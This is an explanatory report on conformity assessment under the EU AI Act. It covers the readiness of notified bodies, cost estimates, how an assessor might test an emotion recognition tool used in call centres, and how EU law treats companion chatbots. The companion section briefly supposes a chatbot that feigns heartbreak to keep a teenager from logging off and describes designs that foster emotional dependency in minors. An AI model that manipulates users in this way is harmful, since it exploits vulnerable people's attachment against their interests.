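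The CV-ranking tool is a harder case because there is often no agreed best candidate. The firm could measure how often the tool's rankings match recruiters' past decisions, but a high score might only show that the tool has copied their prejudices. It could instead compare the rankings with how well people later performed in the job, but it would have no such data for applicants who were not hired. A careful provider would report several measures and explain their limits, but a careless one could choose whichever looked best, because nobody outside the firm would have to question that choice before the tool went on sale.

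### Smaller firms and the cost of compliance

The Act lets small and medium-sized enterprises (those with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets) provide the technical documentation on a simplified form. The Commission has to draw up this form, and notified bodies must accept it. The 2026 amendment extended the option to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff.

Only small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked companies can use simplified quality management. Before the amendment, only microenterprises, with fewer than ten staff, could use it. The Commission must issue guidelines on which elements a firm may simplify. AESIA adds that notified bodies must reduce their fees for small firms in proportion to the firm's size.

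The requirements for the AI system rightly stay the same, since a CV-ranking tool from a firm of ten people can reject as many applicants as one from a multinational. But a shorter file could weaken the assessment, depending on what the Commission's form leaves out. A notified body can ask for more evidence if the form contains too little information. Under internal control, where the main check is an examination of the file, gaps in the form could go unnoticed.

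The official cost estimates date from April 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000 by 2025, and that verification could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. It made these estimates before the Parliament and the Council changed the text and before any notified body had set its fees.

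A company without a quality management system faces a much larger bill. The *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda, Arroyo et al., 2021), written for the Commission, estimated that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. A start-up with one high-risk AI system cannot spread that cost the way a firm with twenty can. Both procedures require a quality management system, so hiring a notified body may add fairly little to a newcomer's total cost. The recitals of the 2026 amendment describe the burden of compliance as "heavier than expected" but give no new figures.

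## Who are the notified bodies, and are there enough of them?

Notified bodies are mostly private testing and certification companies, such as Germany's TÜV SÜD and Britain's BSI, which charge manufacturers for assessing their products. A company that already assesses lifts or pacemakers under other EU laws still needs a designation under the AI Act, though some products have a temporary exception.

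Article 35 of the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of designated bodies and the activities each may carry out, and to keep it up to date. As of late 2026, that list is probably empty or close to it. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, predicted after that year's political deal on the amendment that designation might only begin in early 2027. If that is right, no member state has yet approved a body to assess AI systems under the Act.

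### How an organisation becomes a notified body

To become a notified body, a testing company applies to the notifying authority of the member state where it is established. This public authority assesses, designates and monitors notified bodies, though a state may leave the assessing and monitoring to its national accreditation body, which already checks the competence of laboratories and certifiers. The applicant lists the types of AI it wants to assess and shows that it meets the requirements of Article 31 with an accreditation certificate or other evidence.

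Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help design or market high-risk AI systems, or sell advice that would compromise their judgement. For example, a certifier could not coach a firm on reducing its face-matching errors and then approve the result, though it may still charge that firm for the assessment.

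The body must also have permanent access to enough staff who understand the relevant types of AI, the data and the Act's requirements. It can subcontract work if the provider agrees, but it stays fully responsible and needs enough in-house expertise to judge the subcontractor's work. Staff must keep what they learn confidential, except from the authorities. The body needs liability insurance unless the member state assumes the liability.

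If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited, or two months if it relied on other evidence. The applicant may start work only if nobody objects, or if the Commission decides in its favour after an objection.

The notifying authority must investigate if it has reason to think that a body no longer meets the requirements, and it can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The Commission can also investigate, and can withdraw a designation itself if the member state fails to act. After a withdrawal, the certificates of the body's clients stay valid only if an authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body agrees to take them over. The certificates then last nine months, which an authority can extend. With very few notified bodies, there may be none to take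 the systems over, and an authority might therefore hesitate to withdraw a designation.

### What each body may assess

The European Union's 2026 amendment added Annex XIV, a list of codes that define the scope of a designation. An applicant must use them to specify what it wants to assess.

| Codes | What they cover | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIP | AI in products under Section A of Annex I, with one code for each of 11 product laws | 0102 for toys, 0111 for medical devices |
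| AIB | Biometric systems | 0201 for remote identification, 0202 for categorisation, 0203 for emotion recognition |
| AIH | The underlying technology | 0202 for signals and audio, 0204 for images and video, 0301 for generative AI, 0401 for other emerging AI, including agents |

Authorities can combine a technology code with either of the other kinds. To assess a tool that detects anger in callers' voices, a body would presumably need the codes for emotion recognition and audio, plus the one for generative AI if the developer built the tool on a general-purpose model. A body approved only for emotion recognition in video would have to extend its designation first.

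The codes matter only if some other rule already requires a third party to assess the system. A chatbot, for example, does not have to go to a notified body just because a code for generative AI exists.

Annex XIV also sets no competence test for each code. Each notifying authority must decide what, for example, an assessor of emotion recognition should know, and authorities in two countries could reach different answers. A provider can use a body from any member state, so it could choose one that qualified under the easier standard.

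### Shortcuts for existing notified bodies

A body that wants designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit a single application and go through one combined assessment, and so can a body already designated under a product law. This procedure is available only where the product law provides for it, so it will not help in every sector. A body designated under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act, and it can reuse documents from its earlier designations.

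The amendment also temporarily lets existing bodies assess AI in the products they already cover, without a designation under the AI Act. Their original designation must have included checks on independence, integrity and competence that match those in Article 31. Some bodies may struggle to show this, because Article 31 requires staff who understand AI and data, and an authority that approved a toy-testing laboratory ten years ago is unlikely to have checked for them.

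These bodies must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. The article doesn't specify what happens to the temporary power after that date, but recital 18 describes it as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. If so, the power would expire about six months before the AI requirements for products start to apply on 2 August 2028. A medical device assessor still waiting for its designation would have to stop assessing AI just as demand peaked. Recitals are not binding, so a court might well let a body that applied on time continue, but neither the body nor its clients can rely on that.

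Biometric systems have no such interim arrangement, although their deadline of 2 December 2027 comes eight months earlier. Any private company that wants to assess face matching or emotion recognition needs full designation first, and no older EU law on biometric products has notified bodies that could do the assessments instead.

### What happened with medical devices

The closest precedent is the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which came into force in 2017 and required notified bodies under the old law to seek designation again. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) reports 18 designated bodies in 2020, 36 in 2022 and 52 in 2025. Many of today's bodies were therefore not yet designated when the regulation started to apply in May 2021.

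Medical device manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications by October 2022, but notified bodies had issued only 1,990 certificates, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), carried out for the Commission. At the time, manufacturers had until May 2024 to replace their certificates under the old law. In March 2023, the EU extended that deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others.

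By the end of February 2026, notified bodies had received a total of 32,898 applications and issued 18,010 certificates. The difference doesn't show how many devices are waiting, because the applications include refused and withdrawn ones and 9,724 requests to change existing certificates. Waiting times are a better guide. Of the bodies that had certified both a company's quality management system and its product, 51% typically took 13 to 18 months from the signing of the contract, and 31% took 19 to 24 months.

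Notified bodies blame much of the delay on manufacturers. Only 14 of the 52 told the Austrian National Public Health Institute that more than half of their submissions arrived complete. These are the bodies' own estimates, and they have an obvious interest in blaming manufacturers, but they have made the same complaint for years. They cited a shortage of resources only 30 times as a reason for refusing an application, compared with 156 times for work outside their designation and 131 for incomplete files. This is weak evidence of spare capacity, because an overstretched body can keep clients waiting instead of refusing them.

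The number of bodies is also a poor measure of how much work they can do. Of the 41 in Team-NB's survey, two had issued more than 1,000 certificates each by the end of 2025 and 33 had issued fewer than 300. In the same year, the bodies' internal assessment staff fell by 8% and their subcontractors by 21%, the first drop in over a decade. So capacity did not grow steadily despite the extra time. Certification companies hire when they expect paid work, and a later deadline gives manufacturers less reason to apply now.

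The delays and complex rules seem to have harmed patients as well as companies. A study by the consultancy EY for the Commission found that more than half of medical device companies in the EU had cut their product ranges to cope with the new rules, as RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported in 2026. The EU has since set time limits for the assessors. *EU MDR & IVDR Update*, a summary by the consultancy I3CGlobal, lists a maximum of 120 days for auditing the quality management system and 90 for reviewing the technical documentation. The AI Act sets no time limits for notified bodies.

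If AI assessments took as long as medical device assessments typically do, a provider of biometric software would have needed to sign a contract between June and November 2026 to have its certificate by 2 December 2027. For AI in medical devices, the equivalent period is February to July 2027. Software assessments could well be quicker, because most need no clinical evidence. But assessors will be doing them for the first time and mostly without standards, which Team-NB expects to make the procedures more complex.

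### How ready are the assessors and authorities?

Many existing bodies do not seem to want designation under the AI Act. RAPS's *Euro Convergence* (2025) reports that Koen Cobbaert of the manufacturer Philips told a conference that year that only 20 of Team-NB's 44 members were interested, citing Team-NB's own figure. This worries manufacturers, who would like one body to assess both the device and its AI. The figure covers only medical device assessors, and some may have changed their minds since.

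Recruitment is a problem even for those that do want it. Sarah Mathew of BSI told the same conference that data scientists and machine learning experts were scarce and expensive, and that assessment costs would rise as a result. BSI had been building up its AI staff since 2021. A representative of TÜV SÜD said it hired AI specialists and then had to train them in medical devices. Both companies sell assessments, so they have a reason to prepare clients for higher prices, but the shortage is easy to believe because they compete with AI developers for these people.

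In October 2025, Team-NB warned that a shortage of notified bodies could "massively hinder" the AI Act, Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup*. The association and a related group of notified bodies also asked the EU to reuse their existing notifications and consider reimbursing some of their costs, according to IPN's *TEAM-NB & NBCG-Med*, a summary of their submission. On the manufacturers' side, Al-Faruque (2025), in *Experts look for relief from EU AI Act for medtech industry*, reported fears that the Act's burden would keep some developers out of the EU, at a time when the industry was hoping for lighter rules. Notified bodies and manufacturers have opposite interests on cost, but both gain from predicting trouble, so the medical device figures deserve more weight than either side's forecasts.

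The authorities are late too. Member states had to name theirs by 2 August 2025, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, an overview of the national plans, found a week before the deadline that not all had. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, classed the arrangements as clear in nine member states, partly clear in 12 and unclear in six. Germany's implementing law cleared the Bundesrat, the upper chamber, only in July 2026, according to TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* (2026), a statement from the association of German testing companies. These delays hold up the notified bodies, because testing companies cannot apply until there is an authority to apply to.

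### If they are not ready by the deadline

The Act makes no general exception for a provider that needs a notified body's certificate but cannot find a body to assess its system. A firm selling face-matching software to football stadiums would need only one competent body anywhere in the EU, but that body might have a long queue.

The firm could avoid the problem by launching before 2 December 2027 and leaving the design unchanged, which gives providers a reason to rush products to market. It could also switch to internal control if the missing standards arrive in time. In that case, few biometric providers may need a notified body, and a few assessors might be enough. That possibility makes investing in biometrics risky for a testing company, since its market could disappear within months.

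Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority temporarily allow a specific system onto the market before its assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. For AI in products such as medical devices, only the exceptions in the product law apply.

For police and migration systems, member states must ensure that the market surveillance authority can do the notified body's job (Zenner, 2024). A data protection authority used to handling complaints would have to learn to test face recognition, and if it failed, a private company could not take over. The AI Office is unlikely to fill gaps elsewhere, since it relies on notified bodies itself and its unit for evaluating AI models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

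A shortage of notified bodies can keep sound biometric systems off the market. Unready market surveillance authorities cause the reverse problem, because a shortage of inspectors can leave faulty hiring tools on sale. The provider of a CV-ranking tool can complete internal control and start selling on time even in a country where no authority is able to check the tool. The provider has the same legal duties there but faces little risk of enforcement.

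The legislators could also postpone the rules again, as they did for medical devices, but notified bodies have mixed feelings about such delays. Team-NB (2025) told the Commission that frequent changes and extensions leave manufacturers at very different stages of preparation, which makes assessments more expensive and threatens the bodies' finances.

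## How would an assessor test an emotion recognition system?

The Act opens emotion recognition to third-party assessment more clearly than other kinds of emotional AI, because emotion recognition counts as biometrics. Before testing a system, an assessor has to establish whether it is legal and whether it counts as emotion recognition.

### What the Act covers and what it bans

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, such as a face, a voice, a heartbeat or a way of walking. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) points out that the data does not have to be capable of identifying anyone, unlike under data protection law. A tool that detects anger in a caller's voice therefore counts even if it cannot tell who is calling.

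Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The fine for breaking the ban can be up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Systems that qualify for the medical or safety exception are still high-risk, and so are emotion recognition systems used elsewhere, unless the provider can claim the exemption in Article 6(3). Classifying a system as high-risk doesn't make its use lawful, and a certified system can still break data protection law.

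This table gives examples of where the limits lie. The first row follows from the ban itself, and the others come from the draft guidelines.

| System | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that scores the mood of call-centre staff | Banned | It infers emotions at work |
| Software that infers customers' anger from their voices | High-risk | Voice is biometric data, and customers are not at work |
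| A smartwatch that tracks its wearer's mood | High-risk | It infers emotions, even if only the wearer sees the result |
| A camera that detects a drowsy driver | Not emotion recognition | Fatigue is a physical state, like pain |
| A device that counts a newsreader's smiles | Not emotion recognition | It records an expression without inferring a feeling |
| Software that judges the tone of a typed article | Not emotion recognition | The content of typed text is not biometric data |

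The first two rows could describe the same product, because a phone call includes both a customer and an employee. An assessor should check that a tool sold for analysing customers does not also give managers scores for their staff.

The draft treats an "angry attitude" as an emotion, so providers can't avoid the rules by relabelling emotions as attitudes. In *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), the law firm Hogan Lovells expects this to affect software that measures customer satisfaction in call centres. The exclusion of text, which also matters for chatbots, may be easier to exploit. A provider could transcribe each call, analyse only the words, and argue that it no longer infers anything from biometric data. The draft's example is about typed text, so it doesn't settle whether transcribed speech is also excluded. If the argument succeeds,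 the software could flag the same customers in the same way without any conformity assessment.

The guidelines are still a draft. *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, says the final version is planned for the end of 2026, but *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), from the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says there is no formal timetable. The Commission appears not to have adopted the guidelines by 24 November, because Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), published that day, lists the month's developments without mentioning them. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, though authorities will probably follow them.

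According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a Commission review in May 2026 judged any change to the ban premature but listed proposals to widen it among the issues to monitor.

### Can an expression or a tone of voice reveal an emotion?

A system can't recognise emotions accurately unless people show them in some consistent way. *When You’re Smiling* sets out the classic view, which goes back to Darwin, that each emotion has a typical pattern of facial movements and that people depart from it for reasons such as politeness or a wish to hide what they feel. If that is right, software can infer the emotion from the pattern.

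*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review of the research on faces, challenged this view. It examined whether people reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion, whether they make it only then, and whether the link holds across cultures and situations. The review found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but only about 30% of the time, and they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Software that equates scowling with anger would miss most angry people and label some people angry who are only concentrating. In its draft, the Commission criticises emotion recognition on the same three grounds: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability.

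A later study that Barrett co-wrote, *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, used photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. People also judged the photographs differently once they knew the scenario. This is fairly strong evidence against fixed patterns, because actors are trying to convey a feeling. But a photograph leaves out movement, which may carry much of the information.

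*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on the other side. The researchers showed 2,185 short videos to 1,332 participants who took the survey in English and 61 who took it in Japanese. They recorded 45,231 facial reactions by webcam and asked participants what they felt. When the reactions to each video were averaged, facial expressions predicted the average reported feelings well, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. A correlation of 0.70 means that expressions accounted for about half the variation in average feelings.

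Predictions from one person's face were only modestly accurate. That is good enough for a film studio testing a trailer on hundreds of viewers, but not for a call centre that has to judge one caller at a time. Participants were also told to use their faces expressively so that others could understand their feelings, which probably made prediction easier than it would be in ordinary life. Several of the researchers worked for Hume AI, which develops emotion-reading software.

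*Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes a theory that falls between these two positions. In this theory, parts of an expression reflect how a person appraises a situation, for example as unexpected or unpleasant, and observers infer the emotion from those appraisals. If this also holds for voices, a tool might detect that a call is going badly but be unable to tell distress from irritation.

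The disagreement matters less to an assessor than it seems. Both Barrett's and Cowen's studies suggest that expressions carry some information about feelings and that individuals vary a great deal. Neither set of results can show whether a call-centre tool works, because they concern faces and the tool uses voices, so its provider needs evidence from phone calls.

### A call-centre tool that flags distressed customers

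Suppose a firm sells software that analyses calls to a broadband company and flags distressed customers so that a specially trained agent can take over. The firm reports that the software flags 90% of distressed callers (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of other callers unflagged (its specificity). Suppose also that 5% of callers are distressed.

Out of 1,000 callers, 50 are distressed. The software flags 45 of them and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 flags, about 32%, are correct. As with the stadium software, most flags are wrong because the people it is meant to detect are rare.

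The result changes sharply with the share of callers who are distressed, even if the software stays the same:

| Share of callers distressed | Correct flags per 1,000 calls | False flags per 1,000 calls | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

A firm that tests its software on equal numbers of distressed and calm recordings could truthfully report that 90% of its flags were right. An assessor should therefore ask how common distress is in the calls the software will analyse. The rate might be close to the second row for a debt helpline, and close to the last row for a phone line that books engineer visits.

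Overall accuracy is even less informative. If 5% of callers have the emotion the software is meant to detect, it gives the right answer for 900 of 1,000 callers, but software that never flagged anyone would be right for 950.

The tool may still be useful. A caller it flags is about six times as likely to be distressed as the average caller, and it misses only five distressed people in 1,000 calls. If agents respond to a flag by asking whether the customer is all right, asking 95 people unnecessarily may be acceptable in order to find 45 who need help. For at least half the flags to be right, specificity would have to rise to just over 95% with no loss of sensitivity.

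### Testing for differences between groups

An assessor also needs to see each group's false-positive rate, which is the share of non-distressed callers that the software flags as distressed. The software might wrongly flag people with a foreign accent, a speech disorder or a loud voice.

Suppose the firm tests 200 speakers with a local accent and 200 with a foreign accent, none of them distressed. The software wrongly flags 20 of the first group (10%) and 32 of the second (16%). The gap is 6 percentage points, but chance affects both results. The standard error of the gap is √(0.10 × 0.90/200 + 0.16 × 0.84/200), or about 3.35 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 6.6 points (1.96 × 3.35). The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 12.6 points. Since this range includes zero, the test does not show with 95% confidence that the rates differ.

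The firm could then report "no significant difference", which would be true but misleading, because the same result is compatible with a gap of 12 points. If the true rates are 10% and 16%, a test of this size will miss the difference more than half the time. The firm would need about 490 speakers per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The gap would matter in practice, because for every 100,000 callers from each group who are not distressed, the software would wrongly flag 6,000 more callers with a foreign accent than without one.

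A better approach, in keeping with Article 9, is for the firm to decide before the test how large a gap it would accept, and then show that the true gap is probably smaller. But to rule out a gap of more than 3 percentage points in either direction, the firm would need about 770 speakers per group, even if both groups came out at exactly 10%.

The assessor should also check who counts towards these totals. Only speakers who are not distressed count towards the false positive rate, and 20 recordings of one person should not be counted as 20 people. Missed distress is harder to measure because distressed callers are less common. If 5% of callers are distressed, the firm would have to go through about 4,000 calls per group to find 200 from distressed callers.

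Some of these comparisons require sensitive data. The firm can sort speakers by age or sex fairly easily, but data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin and health more tightly. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The European Union's 2026 amendment extended this permission to deployers, so the broadband company could also test the system for bias on its own customers, who may differ a good deal from the firm's test speakers.

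### How the firm labelled distress

All these error rates depend on someone having decided which callers were distressed. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, argue that research on facial expressions has often confused what people feel with how they look to others, partly because it has relied on posed faces. Voice recordings carry the same danger, and the firm could have made its labels in several ways:

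- **Acted speech:** actors read lines in a distressed voice. The label is clear, but it records what the actor meant to convey, and real distress may sound quite different.
- **Listeners' judgements:** people listen to real calls and mark those that sound distressed. The software then learns to imitate the listeners, including any tendency to mishear unfamiliar accents.
- **Callers' own reports:** customers say after the call how they felt. This comes closest to the feeling itself, but many will not answer, and the most distressed may already have hung up.

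If listeners labelled the calls, 90% sensitivity means the software flagged 90% of the calls that sounded distressed to them. That may be all the broadband company needs, but the firm should then state in its instructions that the software detects calls that sound distressed, not what customers feel. The assessor should also ask how often two listeners agreed about the same call. If they often disagreed, a high score against their combined labels means much less.

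A careful assessor would want at least a sample of real calls in which both listeners and the callers themselves have labeled the caller's emotion. If the software's output matches the listeners' labels well but the callers' labels badly, it is detecting a style of speaking rather than the caller's emotion.

### Who was tested, and what happens to people it flags

The test speakers should resemble the people who will call, in language, accent, age and disability, and the recordings should include bad phone lines and background noise. Cowen and colleagues found that many facial movements differed in intensity between Japan and Western countries but were associated with similar feelings. If the same is true of voices, software with a single threshold could miss distress in people who express it quietly and too often flag people who are louder. A firm that wants to sell its tool in another country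 should therefore test it again there.

The assessor also has to check what the call centre does with a flag. A customer wrongly transferred to a sympathetic agent loses a few minutes. But the company might also keep the flag on the customer's record, where another department could take it to mean the customer is mentally ill or difficult. The assessor should find out who can see a flag, how long the company keeps it, and whether the customer can have it corrected.

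Agents need to know that about two-thirds of the flags are wrong. Otherwise some will trust every flag, while others will notice the false ones and start ignoring all flags. The firm could test whether the flags help by showing them to only some agents, then comparing how many distressed callers each group helped. If agents already notice most distressed callers themselves, the software may add little except false alarms.

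Article 50 of the Act requires the deployer to tell people that an emotion recognition system is analysing them. Some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. A public health helpline would have to do the assessment, but a private broadband company probably would not. Nobody may check what the company's staff do with the flags unless the company or its assessor asks.

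## Does EU law require audits of companion AI?

No EU law requires an independent audit of a chatbot just because it is a companion. An audit is compulsory only if the product also falls into another category, such as medical devices. Companion AI means chatbots that companies design or market for friendship, romance or emotional support, such as Replika or Character.AI, as well as general chatbots like ChatGPT when people use them that way. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, found that the EU has no specific legal framework for companions, though the AI Act, platform law and data protection law may apply to them.

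### Why a text-based companion is normally not high-risk

None of the eight areas in Annex III covers friendship or emotional support, and ordinary chat software is not a product under any of the laws in Annex I. The provider of a text companion therefore doesn't have to carry out a conformity assessment, either alone or with a notified body. It also doesn't have to register the chatbot or record why it is exempt, because those duties apply only to systems that match a use in Annex III. Even if the companion has millions of users, its provider doesn't have to sign a declaration of conformity, although a small CV-ranking firm must sign one.

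A companion that uses a microphone or camera may be treated differently, because the Act classes software that infers emotions from a voice or face as biometric. A companion that detects sadness in its user's voice is therefore probably high-risk. Like other biometric systems, it would need assessment by a notified body unless its provider qualified for internal control. The body would have to consider foreseeable risks to health in general, which Article 9 covers, as well as how accurately the companion reads voices. It could ask, for example, how the companion answers someone who mentions suicide. The provider of a text companion does not have to answer that question for an assessor, even if its product gives the same reply to the same message.

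Some providers of talking companions may argue that they are not covered because their product's purpose is conversation and any sensitivity to tone is a by-product of how the model works. That argument would be hard to sustain if the provider advertised a companion that hears how you feel.

A chatbot with a medical purpose may also need an outside assessment. According to the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), medical device law is likely to cover a chatbot if the company markets it as addressing specific mental health conditions or guiding users through therapy. If the chatbot's risk class requires assessment by a notified body, that body will also check whether the chatbot meets the AI Act's requirements, as with the mammogram software.

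The company chooses what to claim for its product. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression will usually need a notified body's certificate before it goes on sale. A nearly identical chatbot sold as a friend for difficult days will not need one, though the same depressed person might download either.

### The bans on manipulation and the duty of disclosure

The bans in Article 5 of the AI Act apply to every AI companion, whatever its risk level. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI that distorts people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that does so by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the AI causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A companion that pretends to be heartbroken whenever a teenager tries to log off might break either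 ban, if an authority could show that the harm was significant.

It would be difficult to prove that a companion chatbot made a user lonely, because lonely people seek out companions and a provider can reply that the loneliness came first. Loneliness is also not one of the vulnerabilities covered by the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b), so a case about a lonely but otherwise healthy adult would probably have to rely on the ban on manipulation. Neither ban requires a provider to test its chatbot or let anyone else test it.

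*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report from the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes the Act's safeguards against manipulation and dependency as "feeble". That is a fair description of their preventive effect. The fines for breaking a ban are large, but an authority can impose them only after it finds out what the chatbot has been doing.

Article 50 also requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is already obvious. The rule helps people who might mistake a chatbot for a person. It probably does little about dependency, because people who download a companion app generally know it is software and can become attached to it anyway.

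### Replika and data protection law

The best-known action against an AI companion in the EU came from a data protection authority. The Malay Mail (2026) reports that Italy barred the provider of Replika over concerns about data protection and age limits. In February 2023, the Italian authority ordered the provider, the American company Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. Replika had no age check at the time and asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender. The authority was also concerned about the app's effect on children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025, it fined Luka €5 million and found that the age checks the company had since introduced were inadequate.

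The authority could act because Luka had broken rules on personal data. It didn't have to establish whether Replika makes people lonelier or more dependent, and a companion AI that handles data lawfully could still do either. Data protection law requires companies to assess risky data processing before they start it, but they do the assessment themselves.

### When platform law requires an audit

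The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, comes closest to requiring audits of companion AI. Very large platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks from their algorithms, and pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. Snapchat is one of these platforms, so the audit should extend to its built-in chatbot, My AI. But the auditor examines the whole platform and may spend little time on one chatbot.

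A standalone companion is outside this system. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots From Aiding Violent Attacks* explains that chatbots cannot qualify as online platforms because they do not disseminate information to the public. The Commission can designate a large chatbot as a search engine, but this covers only the part that searches the internet to answer a question. A long conversation about a break-up would presumably not be covered.

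| Product | What EU law requires |
|---|---|
| Text companion sold as a friend | No conformity assessment |
| Companion that infers mood from voice or face | From 2 December 2027, assessment by a notified body, or by the provider if it fully applies the standards |
| Chatbot sold to treat a mental illness | Medical device assessment, usually by a notified body, which must also check the AI requirements from 2 August 2028 |
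| Companion built into a very large platform | A risk assessment by the platform and a yearly independent audit of the platform |

### Why the Commission proposed no change to the high-risk list

The AI Act requires the European Commission to review the Act's bans and its list of high-risk uses every year. The first review, COM(2026) 234 of 20 May 2026, considered self-help therapy chatbots that fall outside medical device law. One member state had asked whether they should be high-risk. The Commission accepted that these chatbots affect people's decisions about their mental health, may process sensitive data, and could cause psychological harm.

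The Commission nevertheless proposed no amendment. It argued that medical device law already covers some therapy chatbots and that Article 5 may ban the most harmful systems. Most of the others fall outside the uses listed in Annex III, except those that recognise emotions, and the duty to disclose may reduce some of the risk. The Commission wants to see how these rules work in practice before it considers a change.

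Companions came up again in a public consultation the Commission held in summer 2025, which drew 547 responses. About a fifth of respondents suggested extending the high-risk list, and companions and mental support chatbots were a recurring concern. The Commission gave much the same answer, adding that the DSA and data protection law provide further safeguards where they apply. It promised to monitor these chatbots closely in the coming years.

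In May 2026, there was a reasonable case for waiting to amend the list. The high-risk rules did not yet apply, enforcement of the bans had not begun, and many member states thought it was too early for changes. But it is circular to reject a proposal to add therapy chatbots to the list on the grounds that they are not already on it.

The Commission's limited powers are the bigger obstacle. Under Article 7, it can add a use to Annex III through a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law. But the use must fall within one of the eight existing areas, and it must pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Evidence of harm can satisfy only the second condition. Even if researchers proved that companions cause serious harm, the Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to create a ninth area for emotional support, because the Commission could not.

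The Commission might try to add therapy chatbots to the area covering essential private services. Most uses now listed there concern who gets a service and on what terms, such as credit scoring and life insurance pricing, so a provider could plausibly challenge the addition in court. The Commission did not try this in its review. It also did not consider new areas, because the Act gives it until 2 August 2028 to review the area headings.

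The evidence behind the review was also poorly suited to assessing companion AI. The Commission relied mainly on an OECD database of AI incidents drawn from public sources, mostly news reports, and analysed 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. News reports may cover a suicide that follows months of conversation with a chatbot, but they would almost certainly miss a teenager who gradually stops seeing friends.

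### What the proposed EU KIDS Act would require

On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed a law that deals with AI companions directly, though only to protect minors. The *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* (in full, "EU Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy") also covers social media, video-sharing services, games and app stores. As of late 2026 it is still a proposal, and the Parliament and the Council must agree on a text before any of it can apply.

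The proposal defines two kinds of chatbot, "AI companions" and "general conversational chatbots". In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) finds that the boundary between them is hard to predict but matters little legally, because the same duties apply to both. A company therefore could not escape the rules by calling its companion a general assistant, a loophole that the AI Act leaves open.

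The duties apply by default unless the provider has established through an age check that the user is over 18, according to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*. A line in the terms of service that reserves the app for adults would therefore not be enough. Article 14 contains the main rules for chatbots:

- **Dependency:** providers must avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
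- **Memory:** by default, a chatbot may not use what it learned about a minor in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.
- **Risk assessment:** providers must assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards, though micro and small enterprises don't have to do the monitoring.
- **Younger children:** children under 13 may use these chatbots only if a parent enables and controls their access.

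Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors. The text of the EU Kids Act seems less strict. According to Roeingh, it targets design choices that turn companionship into dependency but does not ban emotional engagement.

The provider would have to predict when companionship becomes dependence. Roeingh describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but after months of them the child may rely on the chatbot instead of on people. The same design could affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Roeingh also notes that much of a chatbot's warmth comes from how developers train the underlying model, which Article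 14 does not expressly address.

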